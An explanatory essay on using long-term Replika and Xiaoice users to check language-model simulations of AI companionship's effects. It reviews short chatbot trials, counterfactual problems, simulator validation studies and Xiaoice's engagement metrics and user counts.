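# Long-term Replika and Xiaoice users as a check on simulated forecasts of AI companionship

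## What is being forecast, and what could check the forecast

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, usually through a phone app (a companion app). Some people have talked to the same companion for years. An experiment that long would produce results very late, so some researchers propose simulating the users instead. A language model plays the user in a compressed version of the relationship and then answers questions in the user's place.

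A forecast might concern whether a particular person will be lonelier after five years with an AI companion, and whether they will be glad they started. "Lonelier" can mean lonelier than when they installed the app, which anyone could check by comparing two survey scores. It can also mean lonelier than they would have been without the app, and somebody deciding whether to start needs to know this.

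The obvious people to ask about long-term AI companionship are those who have already experienced it, and two products, Replika and Xiaoice, have been around long enough to have such users. Replika is an app in which each user talks with a personal chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) calls it the most popular companion chatbot in the United States. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has defended relationships with it, including romantic ones, as important to many of its users. Xiaoice is a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. According to *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), its makers optimised it for long-term engagement with a very large population.

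Outcomes observed in people like these, against which a researcher can score a forecast, are called ground truth.

### How long the trials run

Randomised trials of chatbot companionship have been short. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial, run jointly by MIT and OpenAI, that assigned each of 981 people to one of nine versions of a daily task with ChatGPT. The versions combined three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total.

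Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people. Neither change is much evidence about the effects of chatbots, because every group used one, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, but participants chose how long to talk, and people whose loneliness was rising for other reasons may have talked more. The abstract of what appears to be a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

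*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of the same length from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activations so that some participants got warm, relationship-seeking replies and others got cold, formal ones. After a month, the warmer versions had made no discernible difference to emotional or social health. To compare participants with people who had hardly used the chatbot, the researchers used a separate study in which 1,506 people had a single conversation, but they did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

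Trials that give the control group something other than a chatbot tend to be smaller. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week study of 296 first-semester students, in which only those who texted a fellow student reported lower loneliness afterwards. A supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence daily journal. UBC News' article of the same title (2026) reports that the researchers warn against reading this as evidence of harm, since the chatbot seemed to ease negative mood.

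The longest randomised trial found by late 2026 followed people for five months. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo divided 120 severely lonely Chinese college students into two groups, as Hedrih (2025) reports in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. One group used Replika following a detailed plan of regular emotional check-ins, deep conversations and academic help. The other had counselling and mental-health events, and the researchers encouraged teachers to pay attention to these students. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. This is the most encouraging result among these trials, but students reported their own loneliness and probably knew which group was experimental. The trial also covered only a twelfth of the five years in the forecast.

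Combining short trials does not provide evidence about long-term effects. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI emotional support that found significant short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials did not follow participants beyond eight weeks. For loneliness in older adults, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* could combine only three trials, with a total of 95 people in each group, and some of the trials may have used robots. The interval for the pooled effect includes both a very large benefit and a large harm.

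A longer trial would be difficult to run. Participants drop out of long studies, and people who know that researchers are logging their conversations may talk differently, as Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements*. The control group is probably the harder problem. Its members would have to avoid AI companionship for five years, but a third of the British adults whom Kirk and colleagues recruited had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial.

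### What a simulator does

A simulator is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plays many individual people so that researchers can forecast how real people would respond. It needs a persona, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to supply one. The researcher can give the model a few background facts, such as age, gender and education, or build a "digital twin" of a particular person from that person's old survey answers and interview transcripts.

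The persona then has to meet the companion repeatedly, with some memory of earlier meetings. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) simulated this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user and a small model as the companion. Each session represented a conversation of one to three hours, and the next typically took place the following day. Claude also wrote summaries, which were used to generate later sessions. The simulation tested the companion rather than forecasting the user's life, but a forecaster could use the same method and chain together enough sessions to represent years.

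At the end, the researcher gives the simulated user the same questionnaire a real participant would answer, such as a loneliness scale and a question about whether they would do it again. *AnnaAgent* (2025), which simulates therapy clients who return for several sessions, has seven such questions to test the clients' memory. One is whether the client's mood changed in the days after the last session.

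The question is awkward because nobody simulated the days between sessions. Unless the researcher has supplied events for those days, the model has to invent them. Over five years, much of what makes a person lonely or not will happen away from the app, such as a move, a death, or a new friend at work. Mitchell and colleagues observe that most current simulators cover only a few sessions, that longer runs drift into unrealistic scenarios, and that keeping a persona stable while its circumstances change remains hard.

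The usual argument for trusting a simulated forecast is that researchers can compare the simulator with human data where such data exist, and then rely on it where they do not. Hullman and colleagues object that agreement in one setting cannot rule out systematic bias in another. Simulators tend to overstate the size of effects in survey experiments, which gives the objection some support. Data from long-term users of companion apps would at least narrow the gap between the setting where a simulator is tested and the one it forecasts. There would be more reason to trust a simulator's forecast of five years with a new companion if it had accurately forecast five real years with an old one than if it had only matched answers to a one-off survey.

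### Why a complete record is half of what is needed

Write Y(1) for a person's outcome after five years with the companion, and Y(0) for the same person's outcome after the same five years without it. The effect of the companion on that person is

Y(1) − Y(0).

Each person experiences only one of the two outcomes. For a long-term user, we can observe Y(1) but not the counterfactual Y(0), which is what would have happened to the same person without the companion.

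Suppose a woman scores 2.2 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 when she installs the app, and 2.6 five years later. Her Y(1) is 2.6. If she would have reached 3.0 without the app, the effect is −0.4 and the companion helped her. If she would have stayed at 2.2, the effect is +0.4 and it made her lonelier. Her record is consistent with both possibilities, and would be even if it included every message she ever sent. Her starting score can't substitute for Y(0), because her loneliness could have changed over those five years without the app.

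A randomised trial solves this problem only for averages. The mean outcome in the group without the companion stands in for the missing mean of Y(0), and the difference between the groups' means estimates the average effect. Individual effects remain unknown, so an average effect near zero, like the one Guingrich and Graziano found, could mean that Replika affected nobody or that it helped some people about as much as it hurt others.

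A simulator can easily produce both terms, which is much of its appeal. The researcher runs the same persona twice, once with the companion and once without, and subtracts. But long-term users can only check the run with the companion. Suppose the simulator correctly forecasts 2.6 for the woman above with the companion, but forecasts 2.2 without it when she would actually have reached 3.0. Its forecasts would match everything anyone could observe, but they would imply that the companion harmed her when it helped.

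The treatment also changes over years of use. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) argues that a chatbot with memory is meaningfully different at interaction 500 from what it was at interaction 10, partly because of what the user has told it. The company may have replaced the underlying model in the meantime too. Y(1) therefore depends on a particular history with a particular product, and a simulator has to reproduce that history before its forecast of Y(1) means much.

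People who never used a companion are one possible source of evidence about Y(0), but a poor one without a lot of adjustment, because people who take up companions differ from those who do not. For example, PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that people who felt less connected tended to use social chatbots more four months later.

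Another possible check is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes some people's circumstances in a way that lets researchers estimate an effect. Replika's removal of sexual roleplay in February 2023 changed the companion for many users at once, regardless of what was going on in their own lives. But even a clean estimate from such an event addresses a slightly different question, because it compares how people fared after losing something with how they would have fared had they kept it. Someone who has lost a companion may grieve for it, so they are not in the same position as someone who never had one.

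### Use, well-being and endorsement

The outcome considered so far has been loneliness, but a forecast can concern behaviour, well-being or endorsement on reflection. Behaviour is whether the person still uses the companion. Well-being includes loneliness, depression and time with friends. Endorsement on reflection is whether the person, looking back, is satisfied or sorry that they began.

Companies can count active users far more easily than anyone can measure well-being, and Kirk and colleagues found that use and well-being can diverge within four weeks. At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging (out of 100) than the relationship-avoiding one, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people with the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention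 to seek AI companionship in future than people with the relationship-avoiding ones, but their psychosocial health was no better. When the researchers grouped participants by how their responses changed over time, 23% fell into a group that wanted the AI more while liking it less. A forecast that those people would keep using the AI might well be right, but it would show little about whether using it was good for them.

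Well-being is closer to what most people care about, and researchers have measured it over longer periods, though without random assignment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of the chatbot platform Character.AI for about a year with a broad inventory of thriving. But whoever writes the scale decides what counts as well-being. Two people could finish five years with identical scores and reasonably disagree about whether those years were worthwhile, because one minds having seen less of her sister and the other mostly remembers having someone to talk to at night.

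Endorsement matters most when the aim is to learn what people want from a process that takes years. People asked beforehand are guessing about a life they have not had. Kirk and colleagues found that even within a single month, people's first impressions overestimated how much they would later approve of relationship-seeking behaviour. What people do along the way can reflect habit or attachment as much as approval. At the end, they can at least draw on experience and decide for themselves how much each part of it mattered.

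A serious objection to relying on this judgement is that the companion may have changed the standards by which the person judges. In the same trial, the relationship-seeking versions moved participants more than 14 points along a scale from "tool" to "friend", and someone who sees the chatbot as a friend will probably find it harder to say they wish they had never met it. People also dislike admitting that they wasted five years. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking more than once and by including people who have left, whom the companion no longer influences day by day, but they probably can't remove it.

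Endorsement is a practical measure for scoring a simulator because a researcher can check it without a control group. If a simulator forecasts that a user will say after five years that she is sorry she started, a researcher can ask her. Her regret includes a guess about Y(0), which may be wrong, but whether she expresses regret is still a fact. The trials above mostly measured other things. Fang and colleagues chose loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use as their four main outcomes. Guingrich and Graziano came closer by asking participants whether Replika had been harmful or helpful to their social interactions and to their relationships with family and friends, but those participants had used it for three weeks at most.

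## How simulated people have fared against real long-term data

It makes sense to test simulators on ordinary life before asking how well they forecast life with an AI companion. Long-running surveys have interviewed the same people for many years about their jobs, marriages, health and mood. Researchers can use these records to compare simulated lives with real ones.

Most comparisons of simulated and real people concern a single occasion, though. Hullman and colleagues describe a project in which Joon Sung Park's team interviewed 1,000 people, built a simulated version of each from the interview, and gave the simulated versions questions from the General Social Survey. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But most people change little in two weeks, so this result doesn't show whether the simulations could predict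 how someone will change over five years.

### Fifteen years of a British survey

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, came closer to a long-term test. They compared their system, LifeMem, with Understanding Society, a survey that has interviewed members of British households about once a year since 2009. They used 15 waves of interviews, the last ending in 2024. Of the 77,308 people in the first wave, 14,104 appeared in all 15, and the researchers randomly selected 100 of them. People who stay with a survey for that long may lead steadier lives than those who drop out, which would make them easier to simulate.

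Each of the 100 people had a simulated counterpart that ran on one of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B or Qwen3.5 9B) and began with a demographic profile. At each wave, the counterpart received the person's answers about life events, such as a new job, a birth or an illness, rewritten as statements about "you". LifeMem stores these events in a searchable list and adds the five most relevant ones to the prompt for each question. It also trains a small set of extra model weights for each person and updates them after every wave, so that earlier events can influence an answer even when they are not in the prompt. The researchers then asked the counterparts questions whose real answers had been held back.

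In LifeMem, the simulated person receives each wave's events before answering that wave's questions, so this isn't quite a forecast. One of the "life events" is whether the household has friends or family round for a drink or meal at least once a month. Knowing that about someone in 2031 would make it much easier to say whether they are lonely that year, but a forecaster in 2026 can't know it. LifeMem shows how well a simulator can fill in the rest of a life when it already has the main events.

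Wang and colleagues measured change by looking at pairs of consecutive answers. A yes/no question has four possible pairs: yes then yes, yes then no, no then yes, and no then no. They pooled the pairs across people and years to get one distribution for the humans, P_h, and another for the simulations, P_m. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

JS = ½ KL(P_h ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_m ‖ M), where M = ½(P_h + P_m).

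Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it is 0 if people and simulations change their answers in the same pattern, and with natural logarithms it can't exceed about 0.69. Llama's score fell from 0.389 with only a demographic profile to 0.333 with LifeMem. Qwen's fell from 0.347 to 0.306, and Ministral's from 0.361 to 0.340, though Ministral's improvement was not statistically significant. LifeMem helped, but the simulated lives still changed in noticeably different ways from the real ones.

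The researchers also measured diversity as the probability that two people from the same demographic group give different answers. If half of a large group of widows say yes and half say no, the probability is about 50%. If every simulated widow says yes, it is zero. With profiles alone, the simulated probability differed from the human one by an average of 35 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. LifeMem reduced the gap to between 23 and 29 points.

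Simulated members of a group are likely to be too similar to one another. In a separate analysis of 2,000 people from the World Values Survey, the researchers divided respondents into three groups by socioeconomic status. The real groups' answers overlapped almost completely, but the simulated answers varied less within each group and differed more between groups. Wang and colleagues call this "identity essentialism", because the model treats a group's average tendency as a trait of every member.

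Both measures describe populations, so they are limited as tests of forecasts for individuals. If 5% of people lose their jobs each year, a simulator that makes 5% of its people lose their jobs could get a perfect transition score for that question even if it picks entirely the wrong people. Wang and colleagues say that nobody should use these simulations for consequential decisions about individuals. The 50 questions behind the transition measure also mostly concern housing, work, income, caring, family and education, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that a simulator can predict loneliness.

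Wang and colleagues tested whether more life history would fix the remaining errors, using a simpler method that only retrieves events and puts them in the prompt. They varied the number of events from 1 to 50. The match with human answers improved a lot at first, but beyond 20 events the gains became uneven while the method kept getting more expensive to run. They suggest that listing experiences in a prompt does not integrate them into a lasting picture of the person. That may be right, but they did not test it directly. The small size of the models could also explain the uneven gains, and by the thirtieth event the search may be returning events that have little to do with the question.

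One of their control conditions makes me-too explanations about "knowing the person" harder to accept.

In that condition, the prompt contained five events from other people's lives instead of five from the person's own. For Llama, adding the person's own events reduced the KL divergence between human and simulated answers from 7.15 to 5.29. Adding strangers' events reduced it to 5.57, about 85% of that improvement, and the proportion was similar for the other two models. Most of the benefit of retrieval therefore seems to have come from making the simulated people more varied, which anyone's history could do. The full LifeMem system reduced the divergence further, to 3.45. But the researchers tried strangers' events only with the retrieval method, so it's unclear how much of LifeMem's extra gain depends on having the right person's history.

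### Right direction, wrong size

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, tested many more models over a much shorter period. For their benchmark, PsyDyBench, one model wrote a portrait of each of 300 fictional employees and an account of six of their workdays. Then 36 other models, from nine developers, played each employee at the end of each day and rated engagement with work, creativity, trust in the team, and psychological safety (confidence that the team tolerates interpersonal risk). Vaid and Whillans analysed the 34 models that produced complete results.

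The simulated employees have no real counterparts, so the benchmark compares them with published norms and meta-analyses. This can show whether they behave like people in general, but not whether a simulator would have correctly forecast any real person's week.

On average, the models got the direction right for 84% of the relationships between personality and these ratings, such as the tendency of more conscientious employees to be more engaged. But Vaid and Whillans had used published relationships to set each employee's baseline from their personality, and the prompt included that baseline, so a model could do well by staying close to it. The prompt also gave the employee's typical range, which probably helps explain why 26 of the 34 simulated populations had about the right balance between stable differences among people and day-to-day variation within each person.

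How employees responded to the day's events is a better test. The models got the direction of these effects right in about 73% of cases but greatly underestimated their size. Correlations between a day's circumstances and that day's ratings were around 0.05, while published human correlations range from 0.20 to 0.70. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the day's circumstances accounted for only about 0.25% of the variation in the simulated employees' daily ratings, compared with at least 4% in the human studies.

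Vaid and Whillans suggest several reasons why the simulated ratings varied less than the human ones. A model asked how someone feels tends to give the average of the plausible answers, and averages vary less than individual answers. Training models to give moderate, widely acceptable replies may also reduce variation. Stating the employee's baseline seems to keep the ratings close to it, since removing it raised agreement on direction from 71% to 77%, although the correlations stayed as small as before. Using a larger model did not reliably help. Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model, came closest to the human amount of daily variation, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

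They also argue that small correlations are expected because things like engagement are mostly stable, which leaves little daily variation for events to explain. The correlations rose when they tried exhaustion, fatigue and flow, which vary more from day to day, but only to between 0.06 and 0.08, still well below the published range. Stability also can't be the whole explanation, since engagement is stable in real people too and their correlations are much larger.

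Six days is too short to show how long a change lasts. Someone who gets over a breakup in a month and someone who is still withdrawn two years later could look identical in their first week. For a five-year forecast, how long the reaction lasts may matter more than how strong it is at first.

Vaid and Whillans also report that methods using a person's own measured history improve the overall match with human data, but do little better than chance at tracking that person's ups and downs. A simulator built from users' chat logs could therefore identify which users are lonely but fail to predict which of them will become lonelier.

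### A lifetime of simulated data

*Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (Ming, 2025) is the most ambitious simulation of this kind. It models 2,500 fictional people, with four copies of each. One copy received training in psychological resilience at age 6 and another at age 18, while the other two received a sham version at the same ages. Each copy was followed until age 65 or an earlier death, for up to 59 years. Because the copies start out identical, subtracting the sham copy's outcome from the trained copy's gives Y(1) − Y(0), the effect of the training on a single person, which no real study can observe.

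Resilience training at age 6 reduced the share of people who died by age 65 from 20.2% to 11.1% and increased wealth by 43%. Training at 18 reduced that share from 20.1% to 15.3% and increased wealth by 20%. Ming describes these as causal estimates of the training's lifelong effects.

In the simulation, the training is a prompt instruction to treat setbacks as lessons and find something to do about them. The sham version is an instruction to describe thoughts and feelings instead. Each year, the program draws an event such as a layoff or an illness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the person's reaction. A second, smaller model turns the reaction into numbers. In Ming's example, someone who responds to a layoff by enrolling on a coding course gains a level of education and loses $7,500.

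This gives the training some advantages it wouldn't have in life. The instruction stays in the prompt for decades of simulated time, whereas a real six-year-old might forget most of the course by ten. The smaller model learned to convert reactions into consequences from examples GPT-4 wrote, so the benefits of a good attitude depend partly on which consequences GPT-4 tended to write.

The real data behind the simulation consist of 3,917 research articles, with no records of individual lives. The program showed Gemini relevant findings from the articles as it wrote each reaction. Ming also used effect sizes from the articles to set the probabilities of events, and gives the relationship between resilience and mortality as an example. As a check, she reports that each standard deviation of resilience was associated with a 13% lower risk of death in the simulation, in line with a 2008 meta-analysis.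 But this is weak evidence that the simulation works, because published findings of the same kind went into it.

The comparison for wealth is less reassuring. A one-standard-deviation increase in resilience raised wealth by 24% in the simulation, compared with about 10% for lifetime earnings in the literature. Ming suggests that the benefits compound over a career, which is possible, but the simulated effect could also just be too large. The reported results are also inconsistent, because the average log wealth of the two sham groups differs by 0.02, but the regression puts the corresponding difference at 0.18.

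Ming does warn about "spurious precision" and recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, which seems like the right use for it. The confidence intervals are narrow because the copies are closely matched. These intervals measure how consistently the simulator produces an answer, so running ten times as many copies would narrow them without making the answer more likely to be true. A simulation that compared matched copies with and without an AI companion app would have the same problem.

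### Why a close match can still mislead

Hullman and colleagues show that checking a simulator against real people first can fail as a safeguard even when the simulator's errors are small. Small errors can still bias an estimated effect if they differ between the groups being compared.

Let Z be 1 for people with a companion and 0 for people without one, and let ε be the simulated loneliness score minus the real one. In a simple regression, the error in the estimated effect of the companion is

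Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z),

which here is just the average error for people with companions minus the average error for people without. Suppose a simulator scores companion users 0.1 too high and everyone else 0.1 too low. With equal numbers in each group, its average error is zero, but its estimate of the effect is off by 0.2. If companions really reduced loneliness by 0.2, the simulator would find that they did nothing.

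Errors like this seem quite likely for companion apps. People write a lot online about the kind of person who falls in love with a chatbot, and a model trained on that commentary might portray companion users as lonelier than they are without making the same mistake about other people. High accuracy doesn't rule the problem out. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis based on them was biased by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

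Simulations can also produce effects that aren't there. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 experiments in psychology and management. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans. Several of the companion trials so far have found no significant overall effect, and a simulator that rarely returns a null result would be wrong about those.

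Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine simulations with a smaller amount of human data and use the human data to correct the simulation's errors. For example, suppose 10,000 simulated users have an average loneliness of 2.4 after five years. Another 200 real users from the same population average 2.5, but the simulator's average for those 200 people is 2.3. The simulator is 0.2 too low for these users, so the corrected estimate for the population is 2.6. This method doesn't assume that the simulator is accurate, but so far its benefits have been modest. In one study by Broska and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions.

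For long-term companion users, this method could correct only the forecast of life with the app, because there are no real outcomes for their lives without it.

The same difficulty applies to much larger simulations. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that simulates whole populations responding to events over time. A researcher can pause a run, change something, and let the altered version continue alongside the original. Some of the paper's tests use real outcomes, including consumer confidence figures from after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered them. Researchers can use those figures to check a run that follows real events, but there are no figures for the altered run because the alternative never happened. Zhang, Lin and colleagues want simulations to supply control groups that can't be reproduced from existing reality,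 which is a good reason to simulate them but also makes them very hard to check.

The removal of a companion is a partial exception, because real users experience the altered version and researchers can compare their reactions with the simulated ones.

### What to look for in companion users

None of these studies simulated people who use companion apps, and findings about employees filling in a daily questionnaire may not apply to people in a relationship with a chatbot. Still, the errors are similar enough across the studies to suggest which errors a test of companionship forecasts should check for.

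A simulator will probably do best on the average and direction of change, so success on those shouldn't count for much. It is more likely to get the spread of individual changes wrong. Suppose loneliness doesn't change on average over five years, but individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a four-point scale. If the changes are normally distributed, about 20% of users will end up at least half a point lonelier. A simulator with the correct average but a standard deviation of 0.2 would predict under 1%, missing nearly all the users a forecast of harm is supposed to find.

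Simulations could overstate or understate the size of an effect. Simulated participants tend to overreact to experimental treatments, but the simulated employees in Vaid and Whillans's study hardly reacted to the events of their day. These results may be compatible, because an experiment presents the model with one difference, while a day's events are scattered through a longer story. Researchers also often divide an effect by the spread of people's answers, so a simulator whose answers vary too little can make an ordinary effect look large. A test on companion users should therefore report the change in scale points as well as the standardised effect.

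A check on simulated forecasts should also compare forecast and actual changes person by person, especially among users with similar backgrounds and usage. Suppose two divorced men of the same age had both used Replika every day for three years when it changed in February 2023, and one was devastated while the other was barely affected. A simulator that predicted moderate upset for both would get the average right but be wrong about each man.

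## Xiaoice: many users, few published outcomes

Xiaoice's makers mostly published how many people used it and how long they talked. Comparing forecast and actual changes person by person requires records that follow individual users over time. Xiaoice seems to have been available long enough to provide them. It went online on 29 May 2014, and the company that took it over from Microsoft was still running a companion app eleven years later. A student who started talking to Xiaoice in its first year could have continued through a first job, a marriage and a child.

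### How it produced replies

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe the system they built in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. In China, its persona was an 18-year-old girl. The team had analysed the conversations of millions of people and found that most of those who didn't swear, bully or make inappropriate requests were young women, so they modelled the persona on them.

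The software first rewrote each message so that it made sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. Classifiers then labelled the topic, the user's intention and the user's mood, and the system added any stored details about the user, such as age, gender and interests. Three components proposed replies. One retrieved up to 400 candidates from a database of past exchanges, another used a neural network to write up to 20, and the third retrieved up to 400 suitable sentences from public lectures and news articles. A ranking model scored the candidates, and the system picked one at random from those above a threshold.

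By May 2018 Xiaoice and its users had generated more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies, and 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations. Someone who confided in it would often have received a reply it had already used with someone else, whereas a current language model generates a new one.

The ranking model learned from examples that people had labelled 0, 1 or 2. A reply scored 0 if it was likely to end the conversation and 2 if it was empathetic and likely to keep the conversation going. Another component changed the subject when the user's messages became bland. In one published example, the bot brings up a song shortly after the user says he is going to bed. Continued use was therefore partly a result of the designers training the system to encourage it, and a simulator's correct forecast of that use might reflect only this training.

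Xiaoice's working memory was empty at the start of each session, but the user's profile persisted. A researcher simulating five years of use would need to give the simulated user a companion that had a record of their hobbies but might not have one of what they said the night before.

### What the user counts count

Xiaoice is most often said to have 660 million users. Zhou and colleagues give that figure for July 2018. ITHome's *那个最不像 AI 的语音助手，刚刚离开微软创业了*, a Chinese report on Microsoft's decision to spin Xiaoice off, repeats it for July 2020. Chen (2021) repeats it a year later and gives a separate figure for China. Yet Shum, He and Li (2018) give only 100 million in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, although Shum and Li also worked on Zhou's paper.

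| Figure | Date | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2018 | Shum and colleagues | "Users", with no definition beside the figure |
| 660 million | July 2018 | Zhou and colleagues | "Active users", which the paper equates with subscribed users, on more than 40 platforms in five countries |
| 660 million | July 2020 | ITHome | "Online users" worldwide, from official figures |
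| 660 million | August 2021 | Chen | Users worldwide |
| 150 million | August 2021 | Chen | Users in China |

These figures are hard to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues report 500 million users by August 2017, so the 100 million in Shum and colleagues' paper was either out of date or a count of something narrower. The larger figure later stayed at 660 million for three years, even though WeChat, China's biggest messaging app, dropped the bot for part of that time. A count of current users would presumably have changed, which suggests that the 660 million was a running total that nobody had updated.

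The two figures for 2021 also imply 510 million users outside China, but Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men*, from late 2020, describes Xiaoice's fans as mostly Chinese. Perhaps only the worldwide figure was cumulative.

Many of these people probably did not use Xiaoice as a companion. ITHome attributes most of its reach to partners' phones, speakers and apps, where it also worked as a voice assistant. Someone who asked a smart speaker about the weather could therefore count as one user, the same as someone who talked to a virtual girlfriend for four years. The number of people who used Xiaoice as a companion for more than a year would be more useful for checking forecasts, but it does not appear to be public.

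Xiaoice's chief executive, Li Di, gave Sixth Tone a rough description of its users in 2020. He said that 75% of the Chinese users were male and around 15% were elderly, though they were young on average, and that most came from small towns and villages. He did not explain how the company knew this. Xiaoice used classifiers to guess users' age and gender, so some of these percentages may be based on guesses.

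Even if Li's percentages are accurate, they describe everyone who used Xiaoice rather than those who stayed. Chen found thousands of young women on forums about Xiaoice's virtual boyfriends, swapping screenshots and tips. These women may be a small minority of all users but a large share of the committed ones. A researcher who based simulated long-term users on Li's percentages could get the mix badly wrong.

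### What conversation turns measure

Zhou and colleagues judged Xiaoice mainly by conversation turns per session, or CPS. In their examples, one turn is a message from the user together with the reply. If there are S sessions and session i contains Tᵢ turns, then

CPS = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_S) / S.

"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" reports the average number of conversation turns per session, calculated over millions of users and typically over one to six months. The first version of Xiaoice averaged 5 turns. The August 2016 version reached 23, and the average was still 23 in July 2018. In the paper's comparison, digital assistants averaged 1 to 3 turns and conversations between humans averaged 9, based on its own user study.

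The long averaging period is a sensible precaution because a bot can stretch a single conversation by answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but people get tired of this and stop coming back. Zhou and colleagues also kept adding features that help users finish tasks quickly. These features tend to lower CPS in the short term, but they were expected to strengthen the relationship later.

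Even so, CPS is a poor guide to how a person's use changes over time. Someone who exchanges 23 turns with the bot once a month has the same average as someone who does so ten times a day. The average can also rise because people leave. Suppose nine users each have one session a week of 5 turns, and a tenth has one of 100 turns. CPS is 14.5. If five of the nine stop using the bot, CPS rises to 24. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the number of users, but if "active" only means subscribed, someone who has lost interest without unsubscribing may still be counted.

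CPS is even less informative about well-being or endorsement, because people talk at length for opposite reasons. Sixth Tone interviewed a young man, identified by the pseudonym Ming Xuan, who had been close to suicide after a breakup when a message from Xiaoice moved him to step back. Two years later he credited the bot with saving his life. Chen spoke to Laura, a 20-year-old student who had fallen in love with Xiaoice over the past year and was struggling to break the attachment. A long conversation with either of them would have raised the average in the same way.

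The longest recorded text conversation with Xiaoice ran to 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, or about four turns a minute. Zhou and colleagues offer it as evidence that Xiaoice was forming long-term relationships, which seems a strange reading, since a conversation of that length could take place in a user's first week. They also report a 30-minute limit on sessions, introduced for users' health, and worry about a user who isolates herself by talking only to Xiaoice.

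Xiaoice's developers published one user's history. In his first session he tried out the bot's functions, and within two weeks he was discussing a favourite manga with it. After seven weeks he talked to it almost every day, and by the 71st session, about nine weeks in, it was his preferred choice whenever he needed someone to talk to. In that session he told it that a woman had just turned him down. Researchers could try to reproduce this path in a simulation, but the published history ends there, so it is unknown whether he was less lonely a year later.

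The team constantly ran A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives a new feature to some users but not others, then compares the groups. For example, the component that changed the subject added 0.5 turns to the average in a one-month test. If the team had also asked both groups how lonely they were, it would have had randomised evidence on how a companion's features affect well-being, with far larger samples than the trials by Fang and colleagues or Kirk and colleagues. The team did ask users for feedback on new features, but it mainly reported turns and user numbers.

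Its evidence for an emotional bond has the same limitation. According to Zhou and colleagues, the module that tracked users' feelings substantially strengthened Xiaoice's emotional connection with people. In the test they cite, the module made no significant difference to CPS. The number of users on Weibo, a Chinese social network, grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but they give no figure for growth without the module. Shum and colleagues mention users who reported a more positive outlook and a sense of belonging, but people who write in to thank a company may not be typical.

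### The removals and the filter

Xiaoice's users lost access to it several times. The first time was six days after launch, when Tencent removed the bot from its app WeChat, according to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (2014). It reappeared on Weibo about a month later. Nobody had known the bot for even a week when it was removed, so we can't learn anything about long relationships from this removal.

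By 2017, when Xiaoice disappeared from the messaging app QQ, some people could have been talking to it for three years. QQ later reinstated it. In 2019 it disappeared from WeChat too, and fans feared it was leaving for good. Sixth Tone links these disappearances to conversations that Chinese media regulators considered unacceptable. Xiaoice had once told a user that its "Chinese dream" was to move to the United States. The WeChat removal wasn't permanent either, since Chen describes users building virtual partners there in August 2021.

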